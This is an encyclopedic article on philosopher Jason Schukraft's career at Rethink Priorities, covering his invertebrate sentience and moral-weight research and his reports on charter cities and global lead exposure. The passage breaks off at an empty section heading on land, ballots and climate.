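# Jason Schukraft's career in philosophy, priorities research and philanthropy

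## From a philosophy PhD to Rethink Priorities, up to 2018

Jason Schukraft is a philosopher by training who has worked since 2018 in research and grantmaking connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. He is Program Director for Global Catastrophic Risks Partnerships at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its staff page, *Jason Schukraft*, he leads its search for a wider range of funders for organisations that work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of severe worldwide harm, such as from advanced AI or engineered pandemics.

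### Effective altruism and Rethink Priorities

People in effective altruism tend to group themselves by the problem they work on. At EA Global, the movement's conference, Marcus Davis in 2019 described separate camps for global health, animal welfare and existential risk (threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity). People in all these camps usually ask how much good an extra dollar or hour of work would do, and the camps share some institutions. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends a short list of charities based on cost-effectiveness. The Effective Altruism Forum is a public website where members post research and argue about it in the comments.

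Davis and Peter Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, started Rethink Priorities in January 2018. Davis had previously co-founded Charity Science Health, where he led cost-effectiveness analyses of programmes against global poverty, and Hurford was working as a data scientist at DataRobot. Davis is now the organisation's chief executive. In his 2019 talk he said the two founders wanted to investigate causes that few others were studying and where real progress was possible. They picked narrow topics within animal welfare, global health and nuclear war, such as the raising of fish in hatcheries for release into the wild, and collected what was known about them. They did not set out to rank the fields against each other.

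Schukraft later defended much the same approach on the forum. In his "rough and tentative" view, simple rules of thumb can help compare very broad categories of work, but a whole cause area is the wrong unit for rigorous analysis. He added that he knew of no research organisation, including his own, that really used cause areas that way.

Much of what outsiders know about the organisation's early years comes from a public question session, *We're rethink priorities. AMA* (Wildeford, 2019). Wildeford invited questions from forum users on 12 December 2019, and the staff answered them the next day. The team list had ten people, who worked remotely from many countries. They spent about 80% of their time on research relevant to farmed and wild animals, and the rest on subjects such as nuclear war and a regular survey of the movement's members. Of the $1.79 million the organisation still hoped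 to raise for its work to the end of 2021, $1.27 million was for animal research.

Rethink Priorities published on a web forum rather than in academic journals because its intended readers were funders and the heads of organisations in the movement. Staff thought that these readers were more likely to see a report on the forum than anywhere else, and that few people click through from a post to a separate page or PDF. Upvotes and the forum's prize also gave them a rough measure of whether the work was reaching anyone, and they hoped that regular research posts would encourage other people to publish there too. But they recognised that readers outside the movement might take a forum post less seriously than a glossy PDF, and they were considering PDFs for that audience.

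Rethink Priorities was less drawn to journals, and Wildeford told one questioner that academic publication was a long process of unclear value to the organisation. His colleague Derek Foster, who had trained in public health and health economics, wrote in the Rethink Priorities session that outside academics often had no time to read his drafts properly, and that he worried about making "dumb mistakes" or repeating other people's work. He thought poor access to academic networks was perhaps the organisation's greatest weakness. David Moss, who ran the survey work, answered that his own studies had received plenty of academic review and that the animal sentience research had involved many outside experts.

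A questioner who had worked in animal advocacy raised a more basic doubt. Charities had handed out large numbers of leaflets promoting vegan diets, then stopped when they found better uses for their money. Research suggesting that the leaflets had done little appeared only afterwards. If charities learn such things faster than researchers do, the money spent on research might do more good in direct advocacy. A staff member replied that the order of events was an accident, since the same research done earlier could have ended the leafleting sooner. He granted that animal welfare research had not had much impact so far, but argued that the value of research comes from occasional large successes and that the field was still very young.

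At the session, Luisa Rodriguez, another researcher at the organisation, said she understood that several funders in the movement had used her models of nuclear risk when setting priorities. The founders had hoped to have influence in this way, so her account offers some support for their approach from outside animal welfare. However, she built the models herself and did not say which grants changed as a result.

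### Sentience, welfare and moral status

Schukraft is best known for his research on animals, which depends on four concepts that are easy to confuse. Valenced experience feels good or bad to the one who has it. Pain, pleasure, fear and relief are valenced, whereas the sight of a grey wall may not be. Sentience, in the sense relevant to his work, is the capacity for valenced experience.

Many writers use "sentience" more loosely. When Davis introduced the organisation's invertebrate project at EA Global, he said he was using the word "very vaguely", for some internal process or subjective experience in the animal. A creature that sees colours and hears sounds but to which nothing ever feels good or bad would be sentient in Davis's sense but not in the narrower one, and it could not suffer.

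Capacity for welfare is how well or badly an individual's life can go, as distinct from how well it is going now. A hen in a crowded cage and a hen on open pasture have very different levels of welfare but roughly the same capacity for it. If members of a species feel only faint pains and pleasures, their lives can go neither as badly nor as well as a human's.

Moral status is the degree to which an individual's experiences or interests matter morally. Philosophers disagree about whether it varies among sentient beings. Some hold that equally bad pains matter equally, whoever has them. Others hold that a person's pain matters more than an equally intense pain in a mouse.

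A made-up case shows why intensity of feeling and moral status need separate treatment. Suppose a funder thinks that a day of misery for a fish matters a tenth as much as a day of misery for a human. She may believe that the fish feels the misery a tenth as strongly, or that it feels it just as strongly but has a tenth of the moral status. Either belief leads her to the same grant today. But studies of the fish's nerves and behaviour could overturn her belief about intensity, while her belief about status rests mainly on moral argument. If she held both beliefs, she would have to multiply the two fractions, and the fish's misery would matter a hundredth as much as the human's.

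Schukraft treats capacity for welfare and moral status as separate questions. He told a forum user that he had written about how intelligence and emotional complexity might affect an animal's capacity for welfare, but that he shared the user's scepticism about their relevance to moral status. On that view, a more intelligent animal might have more to lose because it can grieve or dread what is coming, but its pain would not count for more than equally intense pain in a simpler animal.

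### Training in philosophy

Schukraft took his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin. According to his staff biography from the 2019 question session, he specialised in questions where epistemology meets applied ethics. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what people have good reason to believe, and applied ethics applies moral theory to practical matters such as diet, medicine or giving to charity. Animal sentience raises questions in both fields. For example, it is hard to find evidence of whether a crab feels pain, because the crab cannot report what it feels, and there is also the ethical question of how sure people should be before they change the way they treat crabs.

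Schukraft was still working on his PhD in early 2015 and finished it before he joined Rethink Priorities in 2018. The University of Texas at Austin philosophy department's list of graduates, *Ph.D. Career Outcomes*, does not give the title, year or supervisor of his dissertation because it begins with 2020–21.

At the end of 2019, Schukraft was one of only two people with a doctorate on the ten-person team list. The other was Kim Cuddington, an associate professor at the University of Waterloo with a PhD in zoology. Schukraft does not seem to have been sentimental about academia after leaving it. When a forum user asked some years later about applying to doctoral programmes, he advised writing the sample essay purely to win admission. He warned that the result might look very different from an attempt to find and write about "an actual good idea".

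### From Peter Singer to a job advertisement

During the 2019 session, someone asked the Rethink Priorities staff how they had first become involved in effective altruism. Schukraft began his answer with Peter Singer, whose work he had known and found convincing since about 2007. Singer, an Australian philosopher, is best known for arguing that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve extreme poverty, and that an animal's suffering deserves the same consideration as similar suffering in a human. Schukraft did not say which argument had persuaded him, but both became part of the foundations of effective altruism, so he had accepted much of the movement's outlook about eight years before he heard of it.

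Schukraft first heard of effective altruism in early 2015, when William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, came to Austin to give a talk on global poverty. They chatted about *Superintelligence*, which Schukraft was reading for unrelated reasons. The book, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about the prospect of machines far more capable than people and the danger that nobody could control them. Schukraft was struck that one conversation could cover both AI safety and global poverty. He called it "kind of a revelatory moment", after which the movement's ideas fell into place for him. The two topics have little in common except that both are possible answers to the question of where effort does the most good.

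In a separate comment on the forum, Schukraft recalled that by 2018 his only involvement in effective altruism was subscribing to the newsletter and donating to GiveWell's top-ranked charities. He had "completely different career plans", but he saw the job at Rethink Priorities in the newsletter and applied "more or less on a whim".

The two accounts are compatible. Singer had persuaded him early, and MacAskill had shown him how the ideas fitted together, but for three years after that conversation he remained a donor and a reader. His donations show that he acted on his beliefs, but he had not treated the movement as a place to work. By contrast, seven of the other nine people on the 2019 team list had biographies that mentioned earlier work or volunteering for charities or charity evaluators close to effective altruism or animal advocacy, while Schukraft's mentioned only his doctorate.

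Schukraft gave his account of 2018 while working at Rethink Priorities, to support the claim that it brought in people whom other organisations in the movement would not have found. He thought it very unlikely that any effective altruist organisation would have employed him if Rethink Priorities had not existed. Nobody can check this, and people are often poor judges of the careers they did not have. But the details he gave are concrete and fit what is known of the organisation at the time. It expanded quickly in 2018 and deliberately promoted its vacancies to a varied pool of candidates during that year's hiring round. A newsletter advertisement is a plausible way to reach a philosopher who was not looking for such a job.

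In 2019, Schukraft said that he kept at the work mainly because he found it intrinsically interesting. He hoped it would make a difference, but it was so far from any immediate, measurable effect that he did not think much about its impact from day to day. He was still a junior research analyst, and most of his research since joining had been about invertebrates.

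## Research on animal sentience and welfare, 2018 to 2020

Schukraft spent his first years at Rethink Priorities on invertebrate research, which began part-time in May 2018. According to the organization, staff together spent ten to fifteen hours a week on it until November, then forty or fifty, and finished in June 2019. The team members were Schukraft, Davis, Hurford and Daniela Waldhorn, a doctoral student in social psychology who had worked for two animal advocacy groups.

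The idea came from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In a 2017 report on consciousness, he had suggested that a large reference work could bring together evidence from many fields. Much of this evidence is hard to find because the scientists who produced it were not writing about welfare. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a search for "invertebrate welfare" does not turn up experiments on how cockroaches navigate, although these may bear on whether cockroaches are conscious.

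### The invertebrate sentience table

The team chose 53 features that might indicate valenced experience. These features covered anatomy, reactions to harm, learning, cognitive sophistication, trade-offs between motives, moods, responses to drugs and navigation. The team then looked for them in 18 groups of organisms. Twelve were invertebrates: honey bees, ants, cockroaches, fruit flies, spiders, crabs, crayfish, octopuses, sea hares, earthworms, moon jellyfish and the roundworm *C. elegans*. For comparison, the team added humans, cows and chickens, which most people consider conscious, and plants, protists (such as amoebae) and prokaryotes (such as bacteria), which most people do not.

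For each taxon and feature, the researchers chose one of four ratings if there was enough evidence to make a judgement. Rethink Priorities' *Invertebrate Sentience Table* defines "likely no" as a probability of 0–25%, "lean no" as 25–50%, "lean yes" as 50–75% and "likely yes" as 75–100%. Where the researchers found no evidence at all, they wrote "unknown". Each rating gives the probability that the taxon has the feature, not that it is sentient. For example, a "likely yes" for wound-guarding in crabs would mean that crabs probably guard their wounds, whether or not they feel pain.

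Rethink Priorities concluded that an animal's immediate withdrawal from something harmful reveals little about whether it feels anything, since the movement may be only a reflex. Behaviour is better evidence when the animal gives up something it prefers in order to avoid harm. Shore crabs, for example, normally choose a dark chamber over a bright one. When experimenters gave them mild shocks in the dark chamber, the crabs began to choose the bright one, and did so more often and more quickly as the trials went on.

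In another experiment, crayfish avoided light after receiving electric shocks, although the shocks had nothing to do with light. Injecting them with chlordiazepoxide, a drug for anxiety in humans, removed this aversion. Learning without feeling could perhaps explain what the crabs did, but the crayfish result is harder to dismiss, because a drug that relieves an unpleasant feeling in people changed the animals' behaviour as one would expect if they had a similar feeling.

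The team intended readers to use the table in their own arguments. A reader could start with an animal that is almost certainly conscious, such as a cow, pick the features that seem relevant and see how many an octopus or a plant shares. Another method is inference to the best explanation. If an animal guards its wounds, avoids places where it was hurt and responds to painkillers, pain may be the simplest explanation. A "defeater" could undermine that conclusion. For example, humans might do the same things unconsciously, so the team added a column on whether they can.

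The team did not weight the features or give a formula for adding them up. It advised against judging a taxon only by the share of features it had, since that share depends partly on which features the researchers happened to choose. The table also had a flaw that the team had criticised in a 2014 table by the biologist Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues. Sneddon's team had checked 17 features across seven very broad groups, and had marked a whole group as having a feature if a single species had it. Rethink Priorities mostly used much narrower groups but followed the same rule, so a finding in one species of spider could count for all of the roughly 45,000 species.

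Some of the outside scrutiny came through the Effective Altruism Forum. In June 2019 Gavin Taylor, whom Schukraft had never dealt with, left extensive comments on three of the team's posts. They arranged a meeting, and Schukraft later called him "an invaluable collaborator" on many projects. Taylor also contributed research to the table.

They discussed a study in which ants with a paint spot on their heads appeared to recognise themselves in a mirror. Hurford found the results suspiciously clear-cut, since even some chimpanzees fail this test. Taylor agreed that the study was not rigorous, but said he would bet $50 that another laboratory could repeat the result. Rethink Priorities offered to explore funding for a replication. Taylor then heard another academic's opinion of the researchers and became much less confident. The team had kept its entry for ants at "unknown".

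### Inference from behaviour, and the question of AI

In December 2020, Schukraft explained how he read this kind of evidence in *Ask Rethink Priorities Anything (AMA)* (Davis, 2020), another round of questions from forum users. He took it as given that mammals are sentient, and assumed that sentience, like other biological traits, has an evolutionary function. If researchers can work out what sentience does for mammals, and another kind of animal behaves similarly, they may infer that it is sentient too unless they find a reason to reject that inference. He had moved towards thinking that arthropods (such as insects, spiders and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) are sentient, mostly because their behaviour was far more complex than he had realised.

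It is hard to work out what sentience does. While working on the table, Davis had found that some conditioned learning occurs in single-celled organisms, and even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. He largely disregarded such learning as evidence of sentience, rather than concluding that these things might feel. Other behaviours that now look significant could lose their value as evidence in the same way.

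In the same answer, on 15 December 2020, Schukraft said that an early version of the table had included "robots and AIs of various sorts". The systems of the late 2010s had not shown the behaviour he took as evidence of sentience, so he did not feel entitled to infer that they were sentient.

In 2019 he had given Taylor different reasons for setting the AI spreadsheet aside. Filling it in took too many subjective judgement calls, and the team worried that its method would not work for non-biological things. That worry also limits his later argument, because a machine may behave like an animal as a result of its design or training rather than the function that sentience serves in mammals. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) write that scientists are increasingly willing to consider that insects may be sentient and that AI systems could soon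 become so.

### The dispute over numerical estimates

One reader of the table asked for a single "sentience score" for each animal. The team had discussed the idea many times and was evenly split. As a compromise, its members published their personal views together in autumn 2019.

Hurford and Davis gave numerical probabilities. Hurford thought readers deserved the clearest possible conclusions, and that numbers would make disagreements more precise. He had come to find it difficult to name sophisticated behaviours that cows and chickens show but honey bees do not. But he had not written down his estimates before the project and had to reconstruct them afterwards, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence changed his views. Davis published his numbers mainly to be open about his reasoning. He thought it "probably foolhardy" to put them directly into a cost-effectiveness calculation.

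Waldhorn thought the science was too immature to give informative numbers on invertebrates, but good enough to allow some comparisons. She sorted the organisms into six categories, using criteria such as whether they have a pain system, how flexibly they learn and whether experts agree about them.

| Waldhorn's answer to "Is it conscious?" | Organisms |
|---|---|
| Very probably yes | Octopuses |
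| Probably yes | Honey bees, crabs, crayfish, fruit flies |
| Possibly yes | Ants, spiders, cockroaches |
| Possibly no | Sea hares |
| Probably no | Earthworms, *C. elegans*, moon jellyfish |
| Very probably no | Plants, protists, prokaryotes |

Schukraft thought that people working on invertebrate sentience should keep private estimates, but that publishing them was premature. He doubted that they would be much use. A cost-effective programme would probably target insects in general rather than a single species of fruit fly, and a score for one species is little guide to the rest. Even with a good score for a large group, a funder would need more information. In his example, birds have a 95% chance of being sentient and social insects 25%, but the funder still has to know how many days of insect life are worth one day of a bird's life.

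He also expected readers to skip to the numbers, because "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets". He feared that speculative scores would put off the biologists and neuroscientists whose help the field needed.

His worry about spreadsheets was reasonable. In a later discussion of moral weights, a Rethink Priorities staff member pointed a forum user to the published estimates as a source of sentience probabilities. But as another forum user argued, without published numbers, people who need a figure would have to spend hours producing their own from the team's research. That user suggested sharing the scores privately with people who had a specific purpose for them. This might have answered Schukraft's concerns about misuse and reputation, but not his point about birds and insects, since addressing that required a different kind of research.

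### Honey bees and the case for spending more

After the table, the team assessed whether invertebrate welfare deserved more money and began to look for practical ways to help. A report on managed honey bees was due in mid-November 2019, and another on farmed snails was nearly finished. Beekeepers manage hundreds of billions of honey bees at any given time, so even a small improvement in the bees' care could affect a very large number of animals.

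The case for spending more on invertebrate welfare is that invertebrates vastly outnumber vertebrates, but few people work on their welfare. The team argued that even someone who thinks invertebrates probably feel nothing could support the work, because the possible benefits are so large.

Schukraft warned against relying too heavily on numbers. About 440 quintillion nematodes (roundworms) are alive at any time, which looks like a good reason to help them even if they are very unlikely to be sentient. But he put the number of bacteria at about 5 million trillion trillion, more than ten billion for every nematode. By the same reasoning, an almost negligible chance that bacteria are sentient could make them more important than all animals combined. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, where a tiny probability of something enormous determines the result of the whole calculation.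 Schukraft thought there might be a threshold below which people should ignore probabilities, but he did not know where it was.

### Comparing welfare across species

In 2020 Schukraft turned to the question he had raised about birds and insects. He wrote a series of reports on how to compare the moral importance of different species, mainly to help animal charities and their funders divide their money. In his framework, a funder judging a programme needs to know how many animals it affects, how their conditions change and how much that changes their welfare. The change in welfare depends on the animals' capacity for welfare. If species also differ in moral status, the funder has to adjust for that too.

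None of this is directly observable, so researchers need something they can measure. Schukraft wanted measures that track something morally important, are sensitive to differences, work for very different species and are practical to collect. He chose the subjective experience of time as a test case. *The Subjective Experience of Time* (Schukraft 2020) describes an animal with a faster rate of experience as seeing the world rather like a film in slow motion. Such an animal has more moments of experience per second, and therefore more moments of pain for each second it is in pain.

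He distinguished this from boredom, in which people may judge that a long time has passed but don't see those around them moving in slow motion. He held that, of the two, only a real difference in felt duration changes how bad a pain is, and that a pain's badness is its intensity multiplied by its felt duration.

Schukraft estimated a roughly 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways. He identified 13 possible measures of these differences, and thought the fastest species would experience time at no more than 100 times the rate of the slowest, with humans about midway. He put songbirds and honey bees at two to ten times the human rate. These estimates were informed guesses, and in *Research Summary* he called the field "quite speculative". He noted that only a handful of studies had directly investigated such differences in humans, and none in other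 animals.

He examined one measure, critical flicker-fusion frequency, in more detail. This is the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady, and it ranges from about 7 to 200 flickers a second across species. In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Schukraft estimated about a 40% chance that it roughly tracks this experience under ideal conditions. The limited experimental evidence suggested that it does not, and evolution could explain the differences in eyesight without any difference in how time feels.

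Suppose, for example, that flicker-fusion frequency tracked felt time exactly, and that the threshold was 120 flickers a second for an animal and 60 for humans. An hour of pain would then feel as long to the animal as two hours feel to a person. If the pain was equally intense, it would be twice as bad on Schukraft's formula. If the animal felt it half as intensely, the two differences would cancel out.

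Some philosophers reject the idea behind this calculation. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen argues that a pain is not worse because it feels longer, if its intensity, clock time and everything else that matters stay the same. If he is right, an hour of pain is no worse for the animal than an equally intense hour is for a person. Schukraft argues by analogy that since what matters about a shock is how painful it feels rather than how strong it is, felt duration should matter in the same way. But felt intensity could matter even if felt duration does not, and a critic in *The Subject in Subjective Time* objects that the analogy overlooks the idea that time measures how much of an experience there is.

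The science is also still at an early stage. According to LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026), Ishan Singhal, Anil Seth and Jonathan Birch have proposed a framework for studying how an animal combines its sensations into a single moment and how often that moment updates.

### Intensity and the size of brains

Schukraft then studied the intensity of experience. An animal's worst pain might drive it to act as strongly as a human's worst pain does, yet feel no worse than a mild muscle spasm. One forum user suggested that natural selection might favour a wide range of intensities in animals with many competing needs, since they have to rank those needs finely. Schukraft replied that evolution could produce 100 distinguishable levels of pain instead of ten by making finer distinctions within the same range. He suspected this would be more efficient than widening the range,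 but admitted he was speculating.

Forum users also suggested that animals with bigger brains might feel more because they have more neurons. A large brain has enough neurons for many small ones, so if each small brain can support suffering, the large one might contain many times as much. Schukraft answered that large brains are highly specialised and "not just collections of little brains". A piece of human brain might support consciousness on its own, but it would not be a separate conscious being inside a normal brain, because human consciousness is unified. He had also found no neuroscience papers suggesting that the number of neurons determines how intense a feeling is.

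Schukraft's argument about unity is a good reply to the idea that one head contains many small sufferers. It does not rule out that a unified mind with more neurons could feel more intensely, and a lack of papers is weak evidence when scientists understand the subject so poorly. Schukraft did allow that one body could contain more than one sufferer. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and in the laboratory some of these patients behave as if they have two centres of consciousness. He thought it plausible to give them twice the usual moral weight.

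### Bob Fischer and later work on animal and AI minds

Schukraft would have liked to publish more of his research in academic journals, but his employer was reluctant. Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, offered to co-write a paper based on the report about subjective time and took on much of the extra work. Schukraft said the paper was under review, but there is no clear sign that a journal published it.

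Fischer later led Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which produced numerical comparisons of how much welfare different animals can have. The forum post *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience* credits Schukraft's research with motivating the organisation's use of flicker-fusion frequency to inform its moral weights. Fischer's team simplified Schukraft's framework by assuming that only pleasure and pain contribute to welfare and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally in every species. Schukraft had left both questions open.

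Fischer has continued to work on invertebrate sentience. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, a 2025 paper by Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, discusses a much shorter checklist than the 2019 table. The checklist has four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour, and is meant to help people decide when the risk of causing suffering is high enough to require action.

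Rethink Priorities expects to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate projects through the end of 2026, all from grants and donations for that purpose. It has also returned to machine sentience, which Schukraft had hoped to revisit after setting the AI spreadsheet aside. In 2025, its staff developed a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally, and estimated how many digital minds there could be by 2050. For 2026, it plans an AI Cognition Initiative and, if it can raise $130,000, research on whether conscious AI systems should have individual rights, welfare protections like those for animals, or a new legal status.

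## Intervention reports and research management, 2020 to 2022

Schukraft was a junior research analyst at the end of 2019 and a senior research manager by November 2021. At that time, Rethink Priorities listed his areas as global health and development, and moral weight, which continued his work on animals. The exact date of his promotion does not seem to be public.

His work on global health grew out of a 2021 pilot programme funded by Open Philanthropy. The aim was to find ways of helping people that might match GiveWell's top charities. The pilot led to three reports, on lead exposure, charter cities and farmland redistribution. Schukraft wrote the first two with David Rhys Bernard, published on 29 May and 12 June 2021.

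Rethink Priorities then built a permanent team. In its review of the year, Rethink Priorities (2021) described the team as "currently supervised by Jason Schukraft", which is the clearest evidence that he led it, though he did not have the title of director. The four new members were Greer Gosnell, an environmental economist; Ruby Dickson and Jenny Kudymowa, who both had backgrounds in economics; and Bruce Tsai, who was finishing a medical degree. It is less clear who Schukraft reported to. The staff list showed Wildeford, one of the two chief executives, as responsible for global health, but Wildeford told a forum user that Davis, the other chief executive, handled it.

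Global health took up 9% of the organisation's time in 2021 and 16% in the first part of 2022. Open Philanthropy followed its support for the pilot with a $690,000 research contract and recommended a grant of up to $1.5 million over three years for the team's general costs.

### The charter cities report

An intervention report is a short study of whether one way of helping is cost-effective enough to fund. Schukraft and Bernard had about 100 hours for their report on charter cities. A charter city is a new city, built on mostly empty land, whose host government lets it write many of its own laws. Advocates hope that simpler business rules and reliable courts will attract employers, and that people from poorer places will move there. The economist Paul Romer popularized the idea in a 2009 talk. His attempts in Madagascar and Honduras failed, and no true charter city existed when the report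 came out.

The two researchers first worked out what a donor would be paying for. Building a city might cost between $500 million and $10 billion, most of which would have to come from investors and governments. A donor would instead fund advocacy and technical advice, in the hope that a city would be founded sooner or run better. This would help people only if a government gave up a great deal of authority and kept its promise after the next change of leader. The city would also need patient investors, a site with access to trade, and good rules.

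They read the literature and interviewed people in the field. Gyude Moore, a former Liberian minister of public works, told them that African leaders were unlikely to give up that much power unless there was a major crisis or they could copy a spectacular success elsewhere.

In *Intervention report charter cities*, Schukraft and Bernard divided the possible benefits into three kinds. People in and around the city could become richer. The host country could copy the city's policies, as China is often said to have done with the policies of Shenzhen, a fishing and farming area that became a special economic zone in 1980 and later a city of over 12 million. The rest of the world could learn from experiments with new forms of government.

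Advocates had mostly stressed the first kind, which is also the easiest to model. Mason (2019) had done so in *The Case for Charter Cities Within the Effective Altruist Framework*, written for the Charter Cities Institute, the main organisation promoting the idea. His model compares incomes in the city with those in the host country over 50 years, using three sets of assumptions.

| | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
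|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Extra growth per year (percentage points) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Delay before the extra growth | 10 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Institute's share of the credit | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Cost to the institute | $5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Units of value per $100,000 | 332 | 8,188 | 285,917 |

On the same scale, the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly scores 384, and Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms, scores 6,721. Depending on which column is used, a charter city could therefore look slightly worse than GiveDirectly or about 40 times better than Deworm the World.

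The extra growth rate matters a lot, so Schukraft and Bernard looked for evidence about it. The closest they found was a 2017 World Bank study of special economic zones, which are areas with lighter taxes or regulations than the rest of the country. The study estimated economic activity from the brightness of lights at night. Only 65 of 346 zones grew faster than their countries, and the typical zone grew slightly more slowly. Few of the zones' policies seemed to make any difference. Rethink Priorities acknowledged serious weaknesses in the study. Night lights are a rough guide to income, and the largest zones covered 10 square kilometres, compared with about 300 for Shenzhen. Schukraft and Bernard relied on the study more than they would have liked because they could find nothing better.

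They then built their own model, using ranges of values instead of single guesses. Extra growth had a median of zero and a small chance of being very high, and it tended to fade over time. They assumed that the same city would appear ten years later without philanthropic money, so they credited the donor only with the earlier start. They also allowed for the risk that the city would fail, for example because a new government seized it.

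They expressed the result in the terms Open Philanthropy used at the time, which valued a year of healthy life at $50,000 and a doubling of one person's income at $60,000. GiveWell's top charities produced about $1,000 of benefit per dollar, or one healthy year for every $50 spent. Charter cities had an expected benefit of $127 per dollar over 50 years. They put the chance of beating $1,000 at 5% and the chance of a negative return at 40–50%, so the average depended heavily on a few very successful cities.

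Schukraft and Bernard concluded that the direct benefits were unlikely to match GiveWell's charities. They asked readers not to take the figures literally, and thought that advocacy for charter cities probably did some good on average. Their model left out the second and third kinds of benefit, which they thought might be the larger part. They argued that special reform zones in existing places could provide most of those benefits more cheaply. This is plausible, since a reform zone does not require building a city, but they did not model this either.

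### Replies from supporters of charter cities

Mark Lutter, founder of the Charter Cities Institute, had commented on a draft and said that Bernard and Schukraft took his comments seriously. He still thought they were wrong to compare charter cities with special economic zones. Most such zones are small, serve a single industry and have little power to change the law, whereas a charter city would have many industries and much more freedom. He thought Shenzhen was a better guide. Bernard answered that relying on Shenzhen alone would be cherry-picking. He agreed that large, independent zones with several industries would be the best comparison, but he and Schukraft had found no study of them.

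In a longer response in the Charter Cities Institute newsletter, Lutter estimated a 20% chance that a charter city would grow about six percentage points faster than its host country, and a 5% chance that it would grow more than ten points faster. He also drew the opposite lesson from Madagascar and Honduras. Romer had worked almost alone on a small budget, yet he had won over one president and helped prepare the way for several small self-governing towns in Honduras. Lutter was right that the study of small zones might not apply to cities, but his growth figures were personal judgements that he didn't support with a broader set of cases.

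Another forum user, who liked charter cities and had received advice from Lutter, objected to how the report handled neocolonialism. Schukraft and Bernard had written that rich investors might appear to be using poor communities for experiments, and that this criticism would put some people off whether or not it was justified. The user thought they should have asked whether the harm was real instead of treating it as a public relations problem.

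Schukraft replied that they did care whether neocolonialism was bad and whether charter cities would be a case of it, but had set the question aside because they had only about 100 hours. He accepted that they should probably have added a footnote with examples of the criticism. But he also said that their failure to engage with it was "some indication of how seriously we take the argument". This weakens his first explanation, because it suggests they had already judged the objection weak without telling readers why.

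Schukraft did not want to discourage people from working on the idea. When someone who ran a Twitter account for high-impact jobs asked whether to share vacancies at the Charter Cities Institute, he said he would be comfortable recommending it.

### Lead exposure

The report on lead exposure was more encouraging. Schukraft and Bernard split about 90 hours of work on it roughly evenly, and Wildeford managed the project. Lead damages the brain, especially in young children, and raises the risk of heart disease. Official estimates put the loss at 21.7 million years of healthy life annually, compared with 46.4 million for malaria. The authors thought the true figure for lead was probably 30–100% higher, partly because the official method counted lost intelligence only when a person's IQ fell below 85.

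In *Global Lead Exposure Report*, Schukraft and Bernard (2021) put the social cost of lead exposure at $5–10 trillion a year. Most of this figure measures lost welfare, not lost money. They started from a 2013 study by Teresa Attina and Leonardo Trasande, which estimated that lead reduces earnings in low- and middle-income countries by about $1 trillion a year. That study assumed that each lost IQ point cuts lifetime earnings by 2%, while GiveWell's tentative estimate for poorer countries was 0.67%. For this and other reasons, Schukraft and Bernard reduced the estimate of lost earnings to $300–500 billion.

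They then multiplied it by 13, because average income in these countries was about a thirteenth of the American average and they assumed that a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their income. This gives $3.9–6.5 trillion. They valued the health losses at $50,000 per healthy year and raised them by 30–100%, which adds about $1.4–2.2 trillion. Without the multiplication by 13, lead would still be a large problem, but its total cost would be around $2–3 trillion a year.

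Rethink Priorities identified four important sources of exposure:

- **Batteries:** informal workshops break up old car batteries for their lead, releasing dust and fumes and contaminating the soil.
- **Paint:** children swallow dust and flakes from old lead paint.
- **Spices:** some producers colour turmeric with lead chromate to make it a brighter yellow.
- **Cookware:** small manufacturers make pots from scrap metal that contains lead.

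Nobody knew how much each source contributed to lead exposure. In a review of 478 studies of lead in people's blood, battery work was the main source in 118 and paint in only seven. But researchers tend to study heavily polluted places, and paint could do more harm overall by exposing many people to small amounts of lead.

The cost-effectiveness estimates were rough. Cleaning up a battery site in the Dominican Republic had cost between $392 and $3,238 for each healthy year saved, or perhaps $40–300 if one also counted the effect on earnings. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity founded in 2020, had persuaded officials in Malawi to act on lead paint within about six months. LEEP estimated that it spent $11 for the equivalent of a healthy year, well below the $50 for GiveWell's charities. Schukraft and Bernard thought the calculation was fairly well done, but listed several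 reasons why the true cost could be ten times higher, including that Malawi might have been an unusually easy place to start.

Charities were spending only $6–10 million a year to reduce lead exposure in poorer countries, and the authors thought these charities could use another $5–10 million. They recommended LEEP and the larger charity Pure Earth to donors who wanted to fund direct work. They also suggested paying for more blood tests and for studies of where the lead comes from.

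Some evidence suggests that the research influenced later work. In *How Much Economic Productivity Does Lead Exposure Cost the World?*, LEEP cites the report when explaining why its model halves the estimated effect of lead on income. On a fundraising page, Rethink Priorities says its research led a major foundation to move $8 million to a more cost-effective lead programme. The page does not name the foundation or the study, so it is not clear that the 2021 report prompted the move.

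Later research has strengthened the case that lead is a major problem. The World Bank study *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* put its health and economic costs on a par with those of fine-particle air pollution. The Center for Global Development paper *Estimating population lead exposure battery recycling* gives a better, though still very uncertain, estimate of the share from batteries, attributing around 33% of exposure in low- and lower-middle-income countries to battery recycling. Its model suggests that most of the harm comes from low exposure across large populations, which would make cleaning up a few badly polluted sites a limited remedy. Rethink Priorities has since drafted a revision of Pure Earth's model of the harm from each source, but its staff warn in *Improving the lead impact model* that the model is not ready to guide spending.

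### Land, ballots and climate

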